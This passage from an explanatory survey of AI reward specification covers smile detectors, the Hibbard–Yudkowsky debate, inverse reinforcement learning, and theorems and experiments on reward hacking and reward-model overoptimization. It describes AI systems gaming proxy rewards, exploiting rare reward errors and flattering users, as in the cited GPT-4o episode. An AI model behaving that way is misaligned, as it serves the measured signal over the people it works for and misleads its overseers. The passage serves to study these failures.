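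A thumbs-up is less ambiguous than an angry face, but it still records a first impression. OpenAI found this in 2025, when thumbs-up ratings contributed to a flattering version of its GPT-4o model.

### Would a perfect happiness meter be enough?

A designer might respond to this by looking for a better instrument. In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes how conversations about this tend to move from smiley faces to pleasure, then happiness, and finally "true happiness". Suppose an instrument could read felt happiness without error. Whether it would satisfy condition 1 depends on whether felt happiness is the only thing that makes a life go well. Hedonists believe that it is, and they count suffering as a loss.

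The philosopher Robert Nozick challenged hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that could give a person any experience they liked. Someone in the machine would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know that none of it was happening. Nozick argued that if only experience matters, nobody would have a reason to refuse a lifetime of the best experiences in the machine. He expected most people to refuse because they want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.

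Hedonists reply that people may refuse because they distrust the machine, worry about those they would leave behind, or simply prefer the life they have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested the last explanation by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. When told that they were really prisoners, 87% chose to stay. When told nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, and when told that they were rich artists in Monaco, half did. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill with similar effects than to enter the machine.

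These experiments weaken Nozick's argument, since some of the resistance to the machine clearly comes from attachment to one's present life and dislike of the equipment. But about half of De Brigard's students would still have left a pleasant life for an unknown one because the unknown one was real, so the argument keeps some force. A hedonist can answer that these students were mistaken about their own good, because wanting something doesn't prove that having it makes a life better. The disagreement is then about whether a person's considered wishes help determine what is good for them. If they do, the happiness meter leaves something out. If hedonism is true, a perfect meter would satisfy condition 1, but a camera that detects smiles still would not.

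### Contentment with very little

People can also become content with little because they have stopped hoping for more. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox that decides it never wanted the grapes it couldn't reach. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Sen attributed the difference to the widows having learned to expect less, rather than to better health.

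Hedonists can accept much of this. If the widows really did suffer less because they expected little, they were better off in that respect, and a hedonist can still say that good food and medical care would have made them happier. Discounting what people report is also dangerous, because someone else then has to decide what they ought to want. But a machine that relied on reported contentment would have had little reason to help the widows, and a perfect reading of their feelings might not have changed that.

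Even a person with ample choices can rate the same experience differently at different times. In an experiment Daniel Kahneman and colleagues published in 1993, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but remained unpleasant. Asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although a sensor that added up discomfort would have scored it as worse.

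Life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of how their life is going, can also differ from momentary feeling. The parent of a newborn may be exhausted most of the day and still rate their life highly. A considered judgement is what the person would conclude after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. Smiles are mainly evidence of momentary feeling. Silver and Sutton's occasional satisfaction reports come closer to an overall rating, but users cannot report harms they have not noticed.

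### How much a smile tells a designer

The correlations above have a more concrete meaning if expression and feeling follow a joint bell-shaped (bivariate normal) distribution. The probability that the stronger of two expressions goes with the stronger of two feelings is then:

1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With Durán and Fernández-Dols's correlation of 0.30, this would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the tennis players' 0.58, it would be right about 70% of the time. In ordinary conditions, a smile is therefore modest evidence that someone feels good, and better evidence when the observer already knows the person. Neither figure measures how well feeling good tracks human utility, and nobody has a comparable number for that.

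## Can a detector learn to recognise happy people rather than smiling faces?

A recogniser could judge whether people are happy from their voices, their posture, what they say and what has just happened to them, as well as from their smiles. But training might still produce a detector of something other than happiness that the happy examples had in common. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this from 2003 to 2008. Their dispute mostly concerns condition 2, that the recogniser responds to the intended thing in new cases.

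### A euphoria drug and tiny mannequins

In May 2003, Yudkowsky challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific rule that would make superintelligence safer. Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain speed, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, should have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. Experts in human behaviour would train an algorithm to measure that happiness from faces, voices and body language.

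In a reply that Hibbard quotes, Yudkowsky named two other things that would satisfy the rule: "euphoride", an imaginary euphoria drug, and "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the machine would appear to work until it could replace people with mannequins.

The drug and the mannequins are different failures. Someone on the drug does feel good, so even a perfect happiness detector would reward drugging them. A mannequin feels nothing, so only a faulty detector would count it as happy.

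Hibbard answered both by arguing that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world that connects happiness with family, shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. It would then plan for people's long-term happiness. Hibbard wrote that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that his own model of the world never leads him to consider giving her drugs or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

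Planning ahead would keep a machine from giving people ordinary drugs, because it would predict that addiction makes them miserable later. It doesn't solve the mannequin problem, because it only helps the machine predict what its recogniser will report. If the recogniser classifies mannequins as happy people, more foresight will only make the machine better at predicting how much reward they would bring. Hibbard evidently cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, but he did not explain how a machine rewarded for the sound would come to care about the person.

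### The molecular smiley faces

In a draft book chapter three years later, Yudkowsky quoted Hibbard's 2001 article and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) promised a better recogniser and accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

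Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell the images apart. Any two different images are different strings of ones and zeros, which a computer can compare. But that comparison isn't enough to sort images into the categories a person had in mind, because nothing in an image marks it as a good example.

In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky illustrates this with a small training set. The positive examples are three human smiles, and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. After training, the machine encounters a fourth human smile and some molecular smiley faces. One rule counts only the human smile as positive, and another counts the molecular faces too. Both rules fit every training example, so a machine could learn the unwanted one without misclassifying any of them.

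Yudkowsky also tells a story about an Army neural network trained to detect camouflaged tanks. It classified 100 new photographs perfectly, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warns that the story may not be true. In the comments under the essay, the writer Gwern reports that citations for the story never lead to an original source, so it is best read as an illustration.

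Hibbard objected that he had never proposed a primitive network like the Army's. But Yudkowsky's email of 6 June 2006 describes a difficulty that a better network would share. Early on, the machine cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody shows it one labelled "not a smile". By the time it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiling faces will far outweigh people's frowns. The machine will not review its reward function and submit it for correction, because that function is part of what the machine is.

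Hibbard's 2001 design hard-wires the recogniser, so the part that plans can become much more intelligent while the part that awards points stays the same. That design could therefore produce a machine that controls the galaxy but has a crude recogniser, which weakens the charge that such a machine is a contradiction. Hibbard was right, though, that nobody has to build the recogniser so badly.

Hibbard had already given up hard-wiring when he asked Yudkowsky to criticise a stronger version. This version would recognise people as accurately as any human does and keep relearning as people changed. It would also count anyone who died as maximally unhappy, which would remove the reward for killing miserable people. Yudkowsky replied that "recognise accurately" made the right answer sound like a property of the data, and suggested "classify in the same way humans do", which Hibbard accepted.

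Hibbard's next argument is probably his best. People constantly rely on shared classifications, and they agree almost unanimously about what a human is. Hibbard reasoned that if a machine were rewarded when its classifications agreed with people's, a sufficiently intelligent one would learn this consensus and would not count molecular smileys as human.

Yudkowsky had anticipated that a machine rewarded for agreement could make tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" To avoid this, it would need a correct concept of a person agreeing. Hibbard's change helps only with mistakes that people notice while they can still correct them.

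### What a thousand photographs leave open

Bayes' rule gives a more exact version of Yudkowsky's point. Suppose a designer has 1,000 photographs, and everyone in them is either both smiling and happy or neither. The rules "smiling" and "happy" then assign the same label to every photograph. The odds between the two rules after training are:

P(happy | data) ÷ P(smiling | data) = [P(happy) ÷ P(smiling)] × [P(data | happy) ÷ P(data | smiling)]

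Both rules predict the labels equally well, so the last factor is 1 and the odds do not change. If the learning method starts out favouring "smiling" by 20 to 1, perhaps because a curved mouth is easier to detect in an image than a feeling, the odds will still be 20 to 1 after 1,000 photographs, or after a million more of the same kind.

Photographs that the "happy" and "smiling" rules would label differently shift the odds between the two rules. Suppose the designer adds a picture of an unhappy person smiling politely, labelled "not happy", and 5% of labels are wrong. This label has a probability of 0.95 under the "happy" rule and 0.05 under the "smiling" rule, so one such picture multiplies the odds in favour of "happy" by 19. Two such pictures multiply the odds by 361, which turns odds of 20 to 1 against "happy" into about 18 to 1 in favour.

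This result is encouraging, but the designer has to think of the right pictures, and someone has to label them correctly. If the labellers see only the photograph, their labels record who looks happy to them. The rule "looks happy to a labeller" will then fit the labels at least as well as "is happy", however many photographs the designer adds. To tell the two rules apart, the designer needs information from outside the picture, such as what the person said in private or how they felt a week later.

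Yudkowsky adds a counting argument. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into positive and negative. For any new image, exactly half of the sortings that fit the training labels make it positive. A learner that gave all these sortings equal weight would therefore learn nothing about new images. To generalise, it needs an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to favour some sortings over others.

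Many years later, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner replied in the comments that such counting had turned out to be wrong or irrelevant, because real networks have good inductive biases. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games, and networks trained on records of games now play chess. Turner is right that the count does not predict how real networks behave. But a bias that helps a network learn chess need not favour "happy" over "smiling" when both fit the data.

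Another commenter suggested giving the recogniser a third answer, "unlike anything in training", which would refer the case to a human. This would catch many strange cases, probably including molecular smileys. But it would miss cases that differ from the training examples only in a way the recogniser cannot represent, just as a colour-blind inspector would pass a part of the wrong colour.

### Inferring values from behaviour

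A designer could instead try to infer what people value from what they do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), where they looked for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

Ng and Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for everything always solves the inverse problem, because no alternative is then better than what the person did. Many nontrivial reward functions usually also fit the person's behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore added rules for choosing among them, such as preferring a reward function under which the person's actions receive much more reward than the alternatives. These rules play the same role as the prior odds in the photograph example.

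Their basic method assumes that the person acts optimally, but real people make mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns what a person wants into what the person does:

p(R) = observed behaviour

Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket every week and says that she would rather save the money. At least four explanations fit.

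| What she wants (R) | How she chooses (p) |
|---|---|
| To save money | Sensibly, except when tempted |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | By always picking the worst option |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

All four explanations predict that she will buy another ticket next week. Her statements about saving do not show which explanation is correct, because speech is also behaviour, and the last three can account for anything she does or says.

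Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, cannot rule out the three strange ones. Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour, so it is almost as simple as any explanation can be. The sensible explanation also has to distinguish her mistakes from her choices, which probably makes it more complex.

Human values can still be known despite their result. People infer one another's wishes every day because they share assumptions, such as that regret is a sign of a mistake. A machine needs those assumptions too, but it cannot get them from observation and a preference for simple explanations alone.

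*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Joar Skalse, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of a person's reward function remains undetermined when the designer knows how the person's choices depend on reward and has unlimited data. The answer depends on the kind of feedback. Perfectly optimal behaviour leaves a lot open, since it shows only which actions are best. Noisy behaviour, in which people choose better actions more often, also reveals how much better those actions are, but it can still leave open which outcome of an action a person values.

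Suppose a carer's joke amuses a patient half the time and annoys them half the time, and nothing else the carer does causes either reaction. Making tea is worth 4, and the carer tells the joke instead. The joke is worth 5 on average if the reward is 10 for amusement and 0 for annoyance, but also if it is 0 for amusement and 10 for annoyance, so the carer's choices fit both. Now suppose a robot learns one of these reward functions and moves to a ward where the joke amuses patients 90% of the time. The joke is now worth 9 under the first function and 1 under the second, so if the robot learned the wrong one, its mistake would appear only after the move.

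Asking people to compare outcomes directly would remove this ambiguity. Error-free comparisons of whole sequences of events reveal only an order, but noisy ones can also reveal the size of the differences. In a common model, the probability that someone prefers A to B is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the difference in total reward. If people prefer A 88% of the time, d is about 2. This assumes that people disagree with themselves only when the options are close. The calculation would give the wrong answer if they were tired or wanted to please the researcher. Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains why more observations alone would not expose the error.

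### Legg's case for better concepts

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, took a middle position in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He agreed that maximising happy faces was a bad goal, "clearly too shallow to reflect the underlying intent". But he thought that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. In his view, a superintelligent machine might fill the world with happy faces because someone had given it that goal, but not because it had confused faces with happy people.

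Legg blamed the tank network's failure on training it from scratch on a few biased examples. He argued that a machine that learned from vast amounts of varied information would avoid such errors for common categories. It would form good models even of happiness, wisdom and kindness, which people cannot define well.

Yudkowsky answered that some categories make sense only in relation to something complicated. No simple chemical property identifies all poisons, because what counts as a poison depends on the human body. He argued that what counts as good depends on human morality in the same way. Legg replied that he knew hemlock was poisonous without any chemistry, because he had heard how Socrates died. He said a machine could learn about morality from soap operas, political arguments and phone calls about break-ups, and would need to in order to make sense of much human behaviour.

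Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would learn what people believe is right. To predict what a man will do when he thinks a locked safe contains a diamond, the machine needs to know what he believes, but it doesn't need to know whether the diamond exists until he can look. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to predict and manipulate people would not need to distinguish sound moral arguments from persuasive bad ones.

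Large language models have shown that Legg was largely right that machines can learn these concepts. They learned from an enormous range of human writing, and they can explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person. Yudkowsky's distinction still matters when most people are wrong or have no settled view. Legg also suspected that it would not be very hard to find the machine's concept of happiness inside its "brain" and make it the goal, but that would take more than the machine having a good concept.

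### Knowing what people meant

Suppose the household robot understands its owner well enough to know that she smiles politely at guests she wishes would leave. If its reward still comes from a camera that counts smiles, the robot will use this knowledge to invite more guests, even though it knows she doesn't want them, because its reward depends only on the number of smiles.

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, disputed this kind of scenario in his 2014 essay *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is a machine that sets out to make people happy and puts them all on a drug. Loosemore called such scenarios logically incoherent because the machine is too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet holds a belief about happiness that contradicts everything else it knows. In another version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he predicts that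 the machine would notice the incoherence in its design and modify itself, probably becoming safer.

Critics accused Loosemore of defining "superintelligence" as something too smart to behave badly. He answered that this charge fails if there are substantive reasons to distinguish two kinds of system. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay offered one such reason, arguing that a machine stupid enough to confuse smileys with happiness would fail at many other things before it became dangerous.

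That is a good argument against a machine with false beliefs, but the robot with the unwanted guests has none. Rob Bensinger, commenting on *Magical Categories*, summarised the usual reply as "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A machine would modify itself to match its designers' intentions only if it already had the goal of doing what they intended. If designers could give it that goal, Loosemore would have a strong case, because the machine would treat a mismatch between its instructions and what the designers meant as an error to fix. Another commenter noted that people who drink diet cola know it is not fruit juice and still enjoy the sweetness.

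A similar disagreement followed when Turner asked a language model the molecular smiley question and it answered correctly. Paul Crowley, another commenter, replied that developers train such models to produce answers that people rate highly, so a correct answer was unsurprising. Turner's test is good evidence that the model has the concept, but not about what an agent would do if a smile counter determined its reward.

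A designer can, however, connect the knowledge to the reward by using the model that has it as the recogniser. The robot would earn a point when the model judged that the person was really happy. Engineers can build this today, so it now matters in practice how reliably current models perceive the world.

### How reliably current models see

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. They built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

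The questions do not measure how well models recognise happiness, and they derive from questions that some model had already got wrong, so a recogniser might do better in an ordinary kitchen. The fall to 86% may also be less serious than it sounds, because a model with no particular blind spot would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time if it made random, independent errors 3% of the time.

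Consistent errors in a reward function can do much more harm than random ones. A recogniser that checked on someone once a minute for 16 hours would make 960 judgements a day, and a 3% error rate would make about 29 of them wrong. If those errors were random, they would mostly add noise, and the robot would still learn from the other 931. But if the recogniser misclassified the same scene every time, such as by classifying a person asleep in front of a comedy as a contented viewer, a robot seeking more reward could learn to recreate that scene.

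## What happens when an imperfect signal is maximised?

A recogniser that misjudges a few scenes can still rank most of a robot's options correctly. Condition 3 requires the ranking to stay correct while the robot searches for the highest score. Several groups have proved theorems about such searches, and others have measured the effects in language models. Maximising an imperfect signal often helps at first but can do great harm if continued long enough.

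### Proxies that never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can raise a proxy without any risk of lowering the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

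J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is really better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. Suppose the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, because the value of the one unrewarded room can offset that of a rewarded room but never exceed it. If the designer rewards only the attic, a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which are truly worth twice as much.

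Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. It earns 0.5 on average under both the proxy and the true reward. A second policy always cleans the kitchen, which earns 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher under the proxy, even though the second is better.

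Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Two reward functions are unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random) only if they rank every policy identically or one gives every policy the same score.

The proof describes each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights set by the reward function, so it rises steadily in one direction, like height on an evenly tilted plane. If two reward functions rise in different directions, some small change of policy increases expected reward under one and decreases it under the other. Such small changes are possible when policies choose actions at random, because the probabilities can be adjusted slightly. A finite set of policies has gaps between them, and for such sets Skalse and colleagues prove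 that a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions, even if the designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum. A smile counter is therefore hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as human utility does. This standard is very strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable because a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would score badly, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and found that maximising them led to reward hacking in five.

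### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied how much harm an incomplete proxy can do. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and human utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase forever. The robot's proxy includes only some of these attributes.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's search settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on a mentioned one, so the search would not be over.

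Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Human utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and community well-being. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below 0.

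| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Human utility also rises at first, because the site initially had too little revenue and engagement, but then falls below its starting level.

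Their second theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below any chosen level of utility, a condition they call compactness. If an attribute missing from the proxy can also fall low enough, maximising the proxy eventually drives human utility below any chosen level.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because the attribute the proxy omits may have a minimum value that prevents serious harm. In his example, the world has two features, happiness and beauty, and utility is their sum. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss if the world started with 3 units of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every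 utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too.

Neth suggests a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some feature that the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under the model's other assumptions, maximising the proxy then leaves the world worse than doing nothing would. For a robot rewarded by smiles, the condition would hold if no number of smiles could make up for never having another honest conversation.

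Neth also objects that a proxy can be wrong in ways other than leaving something out. It might include everything people value but weigh it badly, or measure something they do not value in itself but that tends to accompany what they do value. A smile is mostly a proxy of this last kind. Neth shows that the first theorem covers such proxies too, because the proof requires only that the proxy rise with the features it measures, not that human utility does.

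The theorem assumes that every attribute competes for resources, so that lowering one always frees resources to raise another. But real goods often support each other. A person in poor health may smile less, so a robot rewarded for smiles could lose reward by neglecting their health. A good that the signal omits is most at risk when sacrificing it increases the signal, as when flattery earns more smiles than honesty.

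The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly updating the proxy can produce steady gains if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast humans react, and always has a proxy based on the attributes that currently matter most. This gives some support to Silver and Sutton's plan to correct rewards along the way. But Neth points out that someone who could measure which attributes matter most in every state would hardly need a proxy.

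### One wrong value

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, examined proxies that are almost entirely correct. In their model, people assign each state x of the world a value f(x), and training gives an agent its own value function g. An optimiser takes g, a starting probability for each state and an amount of optimising power k, and returns new probabilities. It must meet four conditions:

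- At k = 0, the probabilities do not change.
- As k grows, the expected value of g never falls.
- As k grows without limit, all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum.
- The expected value of g also approaches that maximum.

An agent's value function is catastrophic if every optimiser, from every starting point, eventually drives expected human value to its lowest possible level.

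Suppose the world has finitely many states, values run from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that people's values f and the agent's values g differ in at most a fraction β of states. Their Theorem 4.1 covers worlds in which people consider no state perfect, so f is always below 1, and do not value all states equally. A catastrophic g can satisfy the guarantee if and only if β is large enough to allow one disagreement. In the proof, g equals f except in the state people like least, where g is 1. That state is the agent's unique favourite, so any optimiser of g ends up there.

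Theorem 4.2 allows perfect states and assumes that f takes at least three different values. If m states are perfect, a catastrophic g must differ from people's values on at least m + 1 states, because it has to lower the value of every perfect state and raise the value of a terrible one. In a world of a million states with 1,000 perfect ones, that is 1,001 states, or about 0.1% of the total. People who would be happy with many different outcomes are therefore somewhat safer.

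Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Each switch sends one train straight on or makes it turn. Unnecessary turns slow the trains, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

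One optimiser that meets the four conditions is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability p(x) by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to 1:

new probability of x = p(x)e^(k·g(x)) ÷ (the sum of p(y)e^(k·g(y)) over all states y)

Suppose the crash starts with a probability of 0.01 and the other three outcomes with 0.33 each. Expected human value is then 0.33 × (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.66. At k = 10, the weights before rescaling are:

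- both straight: 0.33 × e⁹ ≈ 2,674
- only train 2 turns: 0.33 × e⁷ ≈ 362
- only train 1 turns: 0.33 × e⁴ ≈ 18
- crash: 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220

Dividing by their total, about 3,274, gives probabilities of roughly 0.817, 0.111, 0.006 and 0.067. Expected human value is now about 0.81. Repeating the calculation for other values of k gives:

| Optimising power k | Probability of a crash | Agent's expected value | Expected human value |
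|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

At first, the agent mostly replaces slow routes with fast ones, which is what people want. Human value peaks at about 0.82 near k = 9. But the odds of a crash, relative to both trains going straight, grow as e^(k/10) ÷ 33. By k = 25, human value has fallen back to its starting level, and at k = 35, a crash is as likely as the best outcome.

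The agent's own score rises the whole time, so the designer can't detect the collapse from it. A designer who tested the system at k = 10 would see a clear improvement, even though crashes had already become almost seven times as likely. Making the crash rarer only delays the collapse and gives the designer a longer and better record of success before it. If the crash started with a probability of one in a million, human value would climb to almost 0.9, and the crash would not overtake the best outcome until k reached about 127.

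### Small errors and wrong weights

The problem remains even if the agent's values are allowed to be slightly wrong everywhere. Cross and colleagues also consider worlds whose states vary continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Training now guarantees that f and g rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. However strict this guarantee is, some catastrophic g still satisfies it. To prove this, they add a spike to g at the state people like least, and make the spike so thin that the test almost never samples it.

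Their last result concerns Neth's point about weights. It assumes an agent that cares about every attribute people care about and always wants more of each, but may trade them off differently from how people do. Such an agent ends up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the attributes have limits, each point on the frontier is the favourite of some agent of this kind. Human value can therefore fall as low as its minimum on the frontier.

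In one example, a restaurant agent has two goals, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and reliable data on both. It may still serve as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction. LeCun's set of drives has the same weakness, because a badly chosen weight could let a robot sacrifice nearly all human joy.

### What happened in language models

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues studied reward models, networks that learn from people's judgements to predict how a person would rate an output. Measuring true human approval throughout training would be expensive, so they used one "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on data labelled by the gold standard, then trained language models to score well on a proxy and checked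 the results against the gold standard.

They tracked how far training had moved each language model with the KL divergence, which measures how much its output probabilities differ from those of the original model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy reward model and how much data it learned from. The score starts at 0, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and would return to 0 at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far. This rise and fall has the same general shape as the railway example.

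Larger language models did better overall, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models, and their performance peaked at about the same distance from the original model. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score.

These were GPT-3 models, far weaker than today's, and the gold standard was itself a network. The curves therefore show how two networks' scores diverge, and human raters might have reacted differently. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern with a different training method, which learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller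 models relied more on simple features such as answer length, and correcting for length did not stop the decline.

### Rare but enormous errors

The size of the rarest reward errors partly determines whether a penalty for moving away from the original model prevents disaster. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where extreme values are vanishingly rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are more common. Relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high utility if the errors are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

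Suppose, for example, that one output in a million is worthless but receives 100,000 extra points by mistake. A policy that produces it 1% of the time gains about 1,000 points on average without becoming more helpful. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, because the other 99% of outputs are unchanged, so the penalty is small. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, a one-in-a-million error would add about 5 points, and producing that output 1% of the time would gain only 0.05 points on average.

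Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails. They warn that future rewards may differ, because heavy tails are common in the real world. A reward based on total likes could make an enormous error, since a single post may attract millions, whereas a yes-or-no smile detector that awards at most one point a minute cannot do so in any one minute. Capping the reward removes this danger, but the household robot's photograph can still earn the maximum of 60 points an hour, which is more than any honest option earns.

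### Rewarding the means instead of the end

Some errors are likely because people choose some things only as a means to others. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that cannot tell which is true may reward the means (vegetables) as if it were the end (health).

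Marklund and colleagues show how damaging this can be with a three-state model. In a musical version, an orchestra waits 98 days on average for its next chance to perform, then spends one day on a tiring rehearsal worth −1 and one on a concert worth 100. The full cycle is worth an average of 0.99 a day. Suppose a machine's reward function is correct except that it gives rehearsals 5 points because they lead to concerts. The machine would earn an average of 1.05 points a day from the full cycle, but 5 a day from endless rehearsal. It therefore keeps the orchestra rehearsing forever, at a true value of −1 a day, the worst possible average.

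Their theorem generalises this. Suppose the reward function mixes the true reward with the future reward people expect from each state. However small the share of expected reward, maximising the mixture gives the worst possible result if the final goal is valuable enough and the wait before the next attempt is long enough. They prove this only for the three-state model, but expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the steps leading to them are unpleasant and easy to repeat.

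A common training method produces this mixture. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge only what happens in each clip. If they also consider what they expect to happen after each clip, the learned reward includes those expectations. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward consists only of those expectations and a constant.

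Smiles may have the same fault, since people smile at a wrapped present as well as at what is inside. A robot rewarded for smiles could get them more easily by promising things than by delivering them. This would probably not work on the same person for long, because disappointed people stop smiling at promises.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approached the problem by counting bits of information. They studied objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. Smile counts and most of Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards are of this kind, whereas training a system to imitate human actions is not. Under their assumptions, a fully capable agent stays above a chosen safety threshold only if its reward function contains at least this much information about human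 preferences:

bits ≥ D ÷ a

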